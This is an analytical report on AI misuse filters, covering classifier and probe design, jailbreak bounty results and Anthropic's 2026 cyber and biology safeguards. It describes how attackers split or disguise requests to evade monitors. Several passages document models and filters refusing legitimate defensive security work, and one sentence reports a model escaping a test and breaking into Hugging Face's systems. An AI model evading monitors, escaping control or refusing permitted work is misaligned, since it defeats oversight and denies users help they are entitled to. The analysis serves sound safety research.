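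Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes a related problem that government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute had found. They developed a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges in a way the filters missed. Anthropic responded by rethinking the design of its safeguards instead of only blocking that jailbreak.

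Attacks like these also make the main model less useful to the attacker. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of very difficult science questions. Under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer, accuracy dropped to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. That drop offers some protection, but the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a third that reduces accuracy even less.

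Both weaknesses exist because each filter sees only half of the conversation. The input filter estimates the probability of harm given the request, and the output filter estimates it given the answer. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with an exchange classifier, which estimates

*p*(harm | request, answer so far).

The filter scores the request first, then scores the answer in small batches of tokens as the main model writes it, always evaluating the answer together with the request. This makes a disguised answer easier to recognize, because the request set up the disguise. When a request is scattered in pieces, it often becomes recognizable once the main model starts to reassemble it.

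The researchers didn't need a new training method, because their existing input filter also worked as an exchange classifier. Using it this way made the filters 50% more expensive to run, because a model the size of Claude Haiku 3.5 replaced the smaller model that had checked the answers.

### Putting a cheaper filter first

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a compute-intensive filter on all of them is wasteful. Cunningham and colleagues next built a cascade. An exchange classifier that needed little compute checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a more accurate classifier, which decided whether to block it. Many false positives were acceptable at the first stage because they led to a second check rather than a refusal.

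Take the cost of running the second classifier on all traffic as 1. The first classifier is about a third of its size and cost, so the cascade costs

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43.

The first stage makes up 0.33 ÷ 0.43, or 77%, of the total, which matches the share in the paper. The cascade uses less than half as much compute as running the second classifier on everything.

The whole system cost 5.4 times less to run than the single exchange classifier. This saving is larger than the 2.3 calculated above because the researchers also switched to newer models and made the software more efficient. They attribute a threefold saving to the updated second-stage classifier alone, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade. The paper doesn't explain why this is lower than 2.3, but rounding or longer conversations in the escalated traffic could account for the difference.

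A cascade has the same weakness as RouteGuard's router, because the second classifier can catch only what the first one sends it. The researchers therefore set the first classifier's threshold low enough that it escalated the vast majority of attacks in their internal tests, but a new kind of attack could still score below it.

Escalating less traffic wouldn't have saved much more compute, because even with no escalation the system would have used a third as much as running the second classifier on everything. To reduce compute much further, the researchers needed a first stage that used less.

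### Reading the main model's activations

They used a probe, which estimates harm from the activations, the numbers that the main model computes for each token and normally discards:

*p*ₜ = *σ*(*z*ₜ), where *z*ₜ = *W*ᵀ*ψ*ₜ + *b*.

Here *ψ*ₜ is the list of activations at token *t* from every layer of the model. *W* is a list of learned weights, *b* is a constant, and *σ* turns the score *z*ₜ into a probability. A score of zero gives a probability of 50%.

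A probe needs very little computation because it reuses what the main model has already computed. For Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate filter with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, about 20,000 times as many.

A simple probe has two problems when it judges an answer that is still appearing. One is that a single odd token can produce a very high score. Since one flag is enough to stop the answer, a long harmless answer gives the probe many chances to make a mistake. The researchers therefore trained on the average score over the last *M* tokens:

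*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋ₘ₊₁) ÷ *M*, with *M* = 16 (written as *m* in the subscript).

Suppose one token scores 10 and the fifteen before it score −4. Without averaging, the probe would put the probability of harm near 100% at that token. Averaging the 16 scores gives −3.1, or a probability of about 4%. Averaging over many more tokens made the probe worse, presumably because this also dilutes short harmful passages. In live use, the probe keeps a running average instead, so the system has to store only one number between tokens.

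The other problem is that each training label applies to a whole exchange. An answer labelled harmful may begin with several harmless sentences, and the same sentences could also begin a harmless answer. If every token counts equally, training penalizes the probe for correctly treating the opening as harmless and pushes its estimate there towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave most weight to the tokens with the highest scores:

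*L* = Σₜ *w*ₜ × *ℓ*(*y*, *σ*(*z̄*ₜ)), where *w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ ÷ *τ*) ÷ Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ ÷ *τ*).

Here *y* is the label, and *ℓ* is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. The weights *w*ₜ add up to 1. The constant *τ* controls how much extra weight high scores get, and the researchers set it to 1.

To see the effect, take an exchange with four scored positions, where the average score is −3 at the first three and 3 at the last. The total penalty depends on the label and the weights:

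| Label | Equal weights | Weights that favour high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (the probe was right to flag the end) | 2.30 | 0.07 |
| Harmless (the probe was wrong to flag the end) | 0.80 | 3.03 |

With equal weights, the probe receives the larger penalty for the exchange it judged correctly. The weighted version gives the harmless opening almost no weight and penalizes the false alarm heavily. The probe can't avoid penalties by scoring everything low, because the weights still add up to 1. If all four positions in a harmful exchange scored −3, the penalty would be 3.05.

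Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had never used for training. They set every filter to flag 0.1% of WildChat. About 1.4% of attacks got past the best probe. It did better than the small classifier that served as the cascade's first stage, and almost as well as the larger second-stage classifier. Removing the averaging, the weighting or both made the probe worse.

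However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers, which the flag rate on general chats doesn't show.

### Combining the probe with a classifier

In the final version, the probe reads every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines their scores:

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier).

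Suppose the system blocks anything with a combined score above zero. If the probe gives a harmless chemistry question a score of 2 and the classifier gives it −4, the combined score is −0.7 and the answer continues. If the probe gives a jailbreak a score of 3 and the classifier gives it −1, the combined score is 1.2. The system blocks the jailbreak, although the classifier alone would have let it through.

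Combining the probe with the larger classifier helps only if they make different mistakes. On the red-teamers' exchanges, the probe's scores agreed less with the larger classifier's than the smaller classifier's scores did. The probe and larger classifier together also let through fewer attacks than either did alone, or than the two classifiers did together. The researchers chose the weights for this comparison using the test data, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is, but they report that equal weights did almost as well.

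Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also claims that probes are harder to fool, because a model's internal state is harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final answer. The comparison on stored exchanges is weak evidence for this. If the red-teamers were attacking systems with separate classifiers, as in the earlier bounty programmes, they adapted their attacks to those classifiers and had no chance to adapt them to the probe. Testing the claim would require attacking the probe directly.

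The probe's effect on cost is much clearer. Because the first stage is almost free, the system's cost falls from 0.43 to about 0.055 on the scale used above. This is a 7.9-fold reduction, and Cunningham and colleagues report roughly 8-fold.

### Cost, refusals and successful attacks

For each version, the researchers ran a bounty programme with eight target questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Red-teamers tried some versions far more often than others, so the main measure is high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries.

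| Version | Running cost (two filters = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Flag rate on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe with classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

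The last version is better than the first on all three measures. There is little doubt that it uses less compute, since this follows from how much text each model reads. Anthropic estimates that it uses about 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

Refusals fell by less than Anthropic's summary suggests. In the table, the flag rate fell from 0.073% to 0.050%, or by about a third. The summary's 87% drop compares the new flag rate with the 0.38-point rise in refusals in the 2025 paper. That 2025 figure came from the small sample of 5,000 conversations and a filter for chemical weapons only.

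The flag rate also rose between the cascade and the final version, from 0.036% to 0.050%. This may be because the final version used a stricter threshold or because the traffic had changed. The researchers measured the earlier versions in their first week of use and the final one over a month of shadow deployment, in which the new filter runs on live traffic but its flags have no effect. A stricter threshold could explain some of the drop in vulnerabilities at this last step, but not the improvement over the original two filters, which flagged more traffic and still let more attacks through.

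### Could the drop in successful attacks be luck?

The vulnerability rates are based on very few successful attacks. The exchange classifier's rate is less than half that of the separate filters, but it is based on only two.

Suppose that the exchange classifier was no harder to break than the two filters it replaced. There were 15 high-risk vulnerabilities in 921,000 queries, and 24.5% of those queries went to the exchange classifier. Each vulnerability would then have had a 24.5% chance of turning up there. The chance of two or fewer is

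Σ C(15, *k*) × 0.245ᵏ × 0.755¹⁵⁻ᵏ for *k* = 0, 1, 2, which is about 25%.

So a result at least this good would happen about one time in four without any improvement. The same calculation for the other versions gives the following:

| Compared with the separate filters | Vulnerabilities found | Expected with no improvement | Chance of so few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 3.7 | 25% |
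| Cascade | 5 | 8.1 | 11% |
| Probe with classifier | 1 | 3.1 | 15% |
| All three together | 8 | 12.4 | 4.5% |

None of the three versions alone gives strong evidence of improvement. Together they make it likely that something got better, though a chance of 4.5% is still not overwhelming evidence. The calculation also assumes that successful attacks are independent. If a red-teamer can turn one trick into two or three successful submissions, there were effectively fewer than 21 discoveries and the evidence is weaker.

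The final version's vulnerability rate was 27% of the original's, but the 95% confidence interval runs from less than 1% to about 180%, so these data alone can't rule out that the final version is easier to break than the original. The final version would fail an acceptance rule that requires the test to rule out a loss of protection.

More testing could settle this. If red-teamers had sent the final version 695,000 queries, as many as in the original test, and found four vulnerabilities, such a result would have had about a 2.5% chance of occurring without any improvement. The 198,000 queries they actually sent took an estimated 1,736 hours, so matching the original test would take about 6,100 hours in total.

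The time attackers needed doesn't settle the question either. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the fastest discovery took 30 hours for the final version, longer than for any other. But that version had only one discovery, and the fastest of 13 will usually be quicker than a single one even if both systems are equally strong. The average for the cascade was 33 hours, slightly longer than the final version's one discovery took.

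### What else changed between the tests

More than the design of the filter differed from one test to the next:

| Version | Model it protected | Models used to build the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Haiku 3.5 and a smaller internal model |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| Cascade | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 and an internal model a third of its size |
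| Probe with classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A probe on the protected model and Claude Haiku 4.5 |

Cunningham and colleagues argue that changing the protected model matters little, because the filters contribute most of the robustness. That's reasonable given the earlier tests with and without filters, but the protected model can matter when the difference is only a few successful attacks.

Anthropic also changed the bounty programme for the last two versions. It replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. Higher rewards and more information should lead to more discoveries, so the filters may have improved more than the table suggests. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions. A participant whose attack answered six of the eight therefore had less reason to submit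 it, even though it would have counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

The number of queries is also an imperfect measure of effort. Participants in the earlier programmes had limited credits, while those in the later ones could query the model without spending any. Someone with free access may send hundreds of small variations on one idea, each counted as a query, so the vulnerability rate can fall without the filter becoming harder to break. The final test averaged about 114 queries per hour, but the paper gives no total hours for the other versions, so we can't compare hourly rates.

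### Attackers outside the bounty programme

In 569,000 queries, nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that made the cascade answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model. But Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The final version received about a third as many queries, so the failure to find a universal jailbreak there is even weaker evidence that none exists.

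Independent results since January 2026 are also a reason for caution. In February, the AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against what it calls the best defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Claude and Google's Gemini. Neither result measures how much harder the final version is to break than its predecessors. To measure that, someone independent would have to attack all the versions with the same effort.

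The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models, with their safeguards, that were released six months apart. For certain kinds of harmful request, one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other. Safeguards can therefore differ greatly in strength, even though the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

Anthropic's later tests show how much a bounty programme can miss. An update dated 19 October 2026 describes an automated attacker that Anthropic tested on three generations of its live filters for biological weapons. Anthropic compared it with the best submission from human participants on eight questions per generation. The automated attacker did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty programmes had run for weeks or months.

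Anthropic had aimed to build such a system, so it had an interest in a favourable result. But the result reflects badly on its filters, which makes it easier to believe. The result suggests that vulnerability rates from human bounty programmes underestimate what a well-equipped attacker could find. An automated attacker would also make it easier to compare two versions of a filter fairly.

### How far the result carries over

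The best evidence that Anthropic improved the whole trade-off comes from the stored exchanges. Anthropic tested every filter on the same attacks, at the same flag rate on WildChat, and the combination of probe and classifier let the fewest through. Moving a threshold can't produce this result, but the test covers only attacks that people had already tried and one collection of mostly ordinary chats. Together with the bounty results, it makes a real gain in robustness likely, but its size is very uncertain.

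The gains also came from giving the filter more information or avoiding unnecessary computation. The exchange classifier evaluated the request and the answer together, the probe used activations that the main model had already computed, and the cascade ran the compute-intensive classifier on only some of the traffic. Developers of other filters could try the same changes, but their results may differ because all of this evidence comes from one developer working on one narrow subject. Few people ask a chatbot how to purify restricted chemicals, so a filter can block nearly all such requests without inconveniencing many users. Keeping refusals this low would be harder on a subject where harmful and harmless requests are both common and look alike.

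Developers who reach their main model through another firm's service usually can't use a probe, because they can't see the model's activations. A probe also depends on the activations of one particular model, so the developer has to check it again whenever that model changes. In Shire and Kim's experiments, an old threshold could fail badly after such an update, even when the probe still ranked requests well. A separate exchange classifier is more expensive to run, but the developer can keep its weights when the main model changes.

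Anthropic uses other safeguards alongside its filters. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists bounty programmes, fixes for known jailbreaks, searches for widely available universal jailbreaks, and manual checks on customers it exempts from the filters. Its May 2025 safeguards report also describes paying outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of new jailbreaks.

Mistakes in the surrounding software can also undo a filter's protection. During the first bounty programme, a participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a bug that let users receive up to 128 tokens after the output filter flagged the answer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a much larger gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, the blocking filters didn't run on any traffic from the platforms that Anthropic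 used to collect human feedback. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges in that time.

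## Releasing a stricter filter: the cyber safeguards of 2026

Developers test filters before release with stored prompts and hired attackers, but real users write things these tests miss, and they react when a filter blocks them. A developer can therefore release a new version in stages to find mistakes while they affect few people or none. In June 2026, Anthropic released its most capable public model behind unusually strict filters, withdrew it three days later, and brought it back with an even stricter filter. It then spent the summer loosening its filters.

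### Releasing in stages

The safest first stage is shadow deployment, in which the new filter runs on real traffic and the developer records its verdicts without acting on them. Cunningham and colleagues used this method to measure the 0.05% flag rate of their weapons filter. It also shows the added delay and which requests the old and new versions classify differently. However, the number of flags can be misleading for long sessions. If the filter flags 12 of 200 requests in one coding session, the developer records 12 flags, but in live use the first flag would have interrupted the session and the other 11 might never have happened. Counting sessions with at least one flag gives a better forecast.

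Claude Fable 5.1 had no traffic of its own before its release in September, so Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, according to the Fable 5.1 *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). Customers may bring harder tasks to a stronger model, so Fable 5.1's real false-positive rate could differ from the rate on this sample.

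The recorded scores also let the developer set the threshold using real traffic. To flag 0.1% of a million requests, the developer sets the threshold at the 1,000th-highest score. Before lowering it further, people should read a sample of the requests that only the lower threshold would flag. If they read 300 and find nothing harmful, the harmful share is probably below 1%, so the change would block at least 99 harmless requests for each harmful one. The filter's overall precision could still look high, because it includes the clearer cases above the old threshold.

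Next, the filter starts to block requests, but only for a small share of users, perhaps 1%. The developer can now see whether people reword their requests, give up or complain. The developer learns almost nothing about detection at this stage, because at the earlier rate of 100 harmful requests per million, 1% of a million daily requests contains about one harmful request a day. The developer should assign the new filter by account, not by request. If it handled a random 1% of requests, a blocked user could resend the request and have a 99% chance of getting the old filter.

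A small release works poorly for an urgent fix. While only 1% of users have the stricter filter, the known jailbreak still works for the other 99%, and an attacker who has the stricter filter can open another account. The developer may have to release the fix to everyone at once and accept some unexpected problems.

After the full release, appeals show some of the harmless requests the filter flags, but not how many there are, since most people don't complain. Appeals also don't reveal harmful requests the filter misses, because nobody appeals against an answer they wanted. To check an appeal, the developer needs the disputed text. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began storing all traffic from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find false positives.

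If the results are bad enough, the developer can roll back to the old filter. It helps to decide beforehand what results would justify this, as with an acceptance rule. But rolling back a stricter filter reopens the gap it closed. If the filter includes a probe, as Fable 5.1's does, the old probe may work properly only with the old main model, so the developer may have to roll back the model too.

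### What to do with a flagged request

A false positive does less damage if the user still gets an answer. Suppose a filter's score *p* is a well-calibrated probability of harm, wrongly blocking a harmless request costs *c*, and answering a harmful one costs *h*. Blocking is the better choice on average when

*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, so *p* > *c* ÷ (*c* + *h*).

If *h* is 1,000 times *c*, the developer should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful, even though most of what it blocks near that threshold will be harmless. If a weaker model answers the flagged requests instead, and this makes each false positive a fifth as bad without helping attackers, the threshold falls to about 0.02%. The developer then has a reason to flag more harmless requests.

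Fable 5 used Claude Opus 4.8 as its fallback, so the filter protects only against what Fable can do and Opus can't. In Anthropic's tests of hacking skills, the filter on Fable 5.1 triggered so consistently that the model performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8.

The service could instead ask the user what the request is for. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems, do much the same work as criminals. Anthropic acknowledges that the difference is who does the work and who authorized it. But an attacker can also claim to be authorized. Asking helps more when the answer narrows the task, for example if the user only wants to know whether a server has the latest security patch.

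Verified access establishes who users are outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the Cyber Verification Program gives approved security workers some of the company's models with looser cyber filters. Vetted organisations can also use Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions. Claude Security uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code and suggest patches for people to review, so the customer benefits from the model without being able to give it arbitrary tasks.

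Verification does little for someone who first needs it during an attack, and a criminal could take over an approved account. In September, Anthropic still limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations.

### Fable 5's first three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with separate filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 lists another filter for work that could speed up frontier AI development.

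The cyber filter did well in early tests. An outside bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Another outside tester asked for help with planning cyberattacks, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability) and evading detection. Fable 5 complied with none of these single-message requests, whether the tester sent them plainly or with any of 30 public jailbreak techniques.

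Anthropic had set the filters cautiously and reported that together they triggered in less than 5% of sessions. This figure is hard to compare with a flag rate per request, because a filter has many chances to trigger in a long session. If sessions have 50 requests and the flags are independent, 5% of sessions corresponds to only about 0.1% of requests. The overall rate also doesn't show which users are interrupted most. If 1% of sessions involved security work and the filters interrupted all of them, that would add only one percentage point to the overall rate.

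Security workers did complain. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told the trade publication CSO that Fable 5 had sent his routine incident response and basic forensic work to Opus 4.8. His account, reposted on longform.social, covers only his own first tests, so it can't show how common the problem was.

Fortune (2026) reported that AI safety experts and open-source researchers objected to the filter for AI development. At first, Anthropic didn't tell users when this filter intervened. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), the company explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. It called its choice of a hidden filter the wrong tradeoff, apologized, and switched to a visible fallback. Hiding a filter also removes a check on whether false positives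 are in fact rare, because users can't appeal an intervention they don't know about.

On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. According to Techzine, the researchers had presented the task as fixing code. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

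Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't force a developer to withdraw a model, and mentioned that many users already found the safeguards too broad. It later gave the same tasks to other models. Three less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested on the exploit reproduced it. Anthropic had a strong interest in that result, but other researchers with access to the report could check it because most of the models are public.

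### The return with a stricter filter

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new cyber filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new filter also flags harmless requests more often than the old one during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic doesn't say how often either filter does this.

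The 99% figure covers the technique that Anthropic trained the filter to catch, so it doesn't measure how well the filter would handle a new one. Government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tried both versions. Anthropic writes that they found the safeguards extraordinarily strong but gives no figures from their tests.

Users worldwide regained access on the same day, apparently without an earlier trial on a small share of them. A shadow deployment wasn't possible during the suspension because there was no live traffic. But under its 30-day retention rule, Anthropic probably still had the requests from 9 to 12 June, and could have run both filters on them to see how many more harmless requests the new one flagged.

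Some of the false positives are deliberate. Anthropic sets its filters to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A minor jailbreak may then get an attacker into this band without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic had already made the margin larger for Fable 5's launch than for any earlier model, and the July filter added to the false positives. After the return, Anthropic published the categories that the cyber filter works with:

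| Category | Examples | What the filter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block for the general public |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, log analysis, incident response | Allow |

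The incident response Lee described is benign on this list, so Anthropic's policy gave no reason to divert it. The July filter also made more mistakes on debugging, another benign use.

Anthropic also proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for rating cyber jailbreaks. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 regardless of the other factors. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, the Amazon technique would probably rate at or near 0, yet it led to a stricter filter for every user. If a scale had already been agreed, Anthropic might have been able to justify a smaller change.

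### Loosening the filters again

The first large correction was in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company narrowed a filter that had blocked almost all biology questions when Fable 5 launched. Staff rewrote the rules to specify in detail which harmless uses were exempt, asked experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the filter. They then checked that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. The update, on 7 August, cut biology fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 now usually answers questions about lab results or symptoms, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

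The cyber filter followed on 1 September, with Fable 5.1. Anthropic reports that people using Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. The published figures leave many gaps:

| Date | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June, launch | Fable 5 complied with none of one tester's single-message cyber requests | All filters together triggered in under 5% of sessions |
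| 1 July, return | Over 99% of attempts with the reported technique blocked | More flags in coding and debugging, no rate given |
| 7 August, biology | Filter still "generally" triggers, no rate given | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| 1 September, Fable 5.1 | All or nearly all items flagged in Anthropic's test of harmful cyber categories | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per Claude Code session |

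Anthropic also changed the rule, so the 60% reduction in interventions doesn't measure how much better the filter became at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Suppose the old filter intervened 100 times, 30 of them on such searches. The new rule alone would remove those 30, so a better filter could explain only the other 30 of the 60 interventions that disappeared.

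Anthropic compares the new filter with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which seems to mean the stricter July version. If the July version had raised interventions by half, a 60% cut would leave them 40% below the level at launch. The system card confirms that Fable 5.1 causes fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, but more than Opus 5, a less capable model.

Anthropic's own capability tests support the new rule of allowing searches for vulnerabilities while continuing to block exploits. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 found vulnerabilities in 78.7% of trials on open-source software and Opus 5 in 79.4%, so the stronger model gave attackers no advantage at finding them. But in a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit in 98.0% of trials and Opus 5 in 52.4%. Fable 5.1 still refuses to look for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, because attackers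 are more likely than defenders to lack the source code.

The most direct test of whether the looser filter remained as hard to break used an automated attacker. It tried to complete hacking tasks with up to 400 calls to the model, going back to an earlier point whenever the filter blocked it. Over eight runs per model, Anthropic found Fable 5.1 comparably robust to Fable 5. Outside tests matter here because Anthropic designed both the attacker and the filter, and had used attacks from automated red-teamers to train the filter.

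The outside firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for known vulnerabilities. It never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. But in ten sessions, the testers split the job into requests that looked defensive or educational and hid the target and the overall aim from Fable 5.1. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit, with a less capable model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1's help, but reports no test of this. A filter that judges each conversation separately will have trouble with such attacks, because the harmful purpose appears only when someone combines the answers.

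Another firm, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful answers to none of the harmful questions and two of the dual-use ones. With only 100 harmful questions tested, the true success rate on such questions could still be as high as about 3%. These outside results suggest that Fable 5.1 is hard to misuse, but they don't show whether it is easier or harder to misuse than Fable 5.

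OpenAI faced similar pressure. Techzine reported that OpenAI staggered the release of its GPT-5.6 models instead of releasing them generally, apparently because of what had happened to Fable 5. IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?* also describes GPT-5.6 Sol as having increasingly strict cyber safeguards. Neither article gives the share of harmful or harmless requests that those safeguards stop, so they can't be used to compare OpenAI's filters with Anthropic's.

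### Who pays for the false positives

The best figures on refusals of defensive work come from a study that predates Fable 5. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, describes how the security team at Scale, an AI data company, analysed 2,390 requests from a student competition. The students defended live computer systems while professionals attacked them, so every request came from someone with a legitimate purpose. Models refused 12.2% of the requests outright, and the rate varied greatly by task:

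| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a request when it contained words such as "exploit" or "payload". Campbell concludes that models react more to vocabulary than to intent. That may be right, but requests about malware contain more of these words, and a model might refuse them because of the task itself. Testing the same requests without these words would separate the two explanations.

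The researchers similarly removed claims of authorization, such as "I'm on the blue team", from refused prompts, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This suggests that asking users for context could backfire if the model treats the answer as a warning sign. But models don't always respond the same way twice, so some refused prompts would probably succeed if resent unchanged. Campbell doesn't say whether the 21.8% comes from resending the original prompts, which would account for this variation.

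The study measured refusals by the models and doesn't mention separate filters, so its percentages aren't false-positive rates for Fable 5's cyber filter. They do show that a language model can misclassify defensive requests as attacks, and filters are often language models too. The study included no requests from attackers, so it can't show how much harm the models prevented.

Defenders argue that these refusals help attackers. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, points out that each refusal sends an analyst back to manual work when time is short. In his main example, from July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, and the company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. Attackers can use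 such models from the start and remove any safety training. Bianco works for Cisco Talos, the research arm of a security vendor, but his argument doesn't depend on his employer's products.

Anthropic argues that if it had not started with a broad filter, it would have had to hold back Fable 5 for weeks or months, even from people whose work has nothing to do with biology. The same reasoning applies to cybersecurity. A programmer who gets Fable 5 for most tasks and Opus 4.8 for the rest is better off than one who gets only Opus 4.8. But an analyst whose work always triggers the filter gains nothing from the early release, and may have to deal with attackers who have found a way to use the new model.

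A filter can deny an attacker only the capabilities that the best available unfiltered model lacks. Bianco believes that open-weight models have closed most of this gap, and IBM describes GLM-5.2 as on par with Mythos on benchmarks. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. General benchmarks can't resolve this disagreement, because two models can be equally good at finding flaws but far apart at exploiting them, as Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were. Resolving it would require running the best open-weight models on the same exploit tests. If they did nearly as well, most of the cyber filter's restrictions would add very little protection, and Anthropic should narrow the filter further.

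Jeff Crume, an engineer at IBM, takes a position between the two. He thinks that developers will always be fighting a losing battle with safeguards, because an attacker needs only one unguarded model, but that the effort is still worthwhile. IBM is one of the companies working with Anthropic on its jailbreak scale.

Anthropic also lost some goodwill because its early filters were strict. Joseph Perla, who runs a company that routes requests between models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. The broad filters stayed in place for about eight weeks in biology and twelve in cybersecurity. By Anthropic's later standard, most of the biology questions it diverted in June could have gone to Fable 5.

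Bianco advises security teams to record how often their model refuses and to keep another model ready. If teams shared those records with developers, developers could set a separate false-positive limit for security work in a release, instead of relying on an average over all users' sessions.
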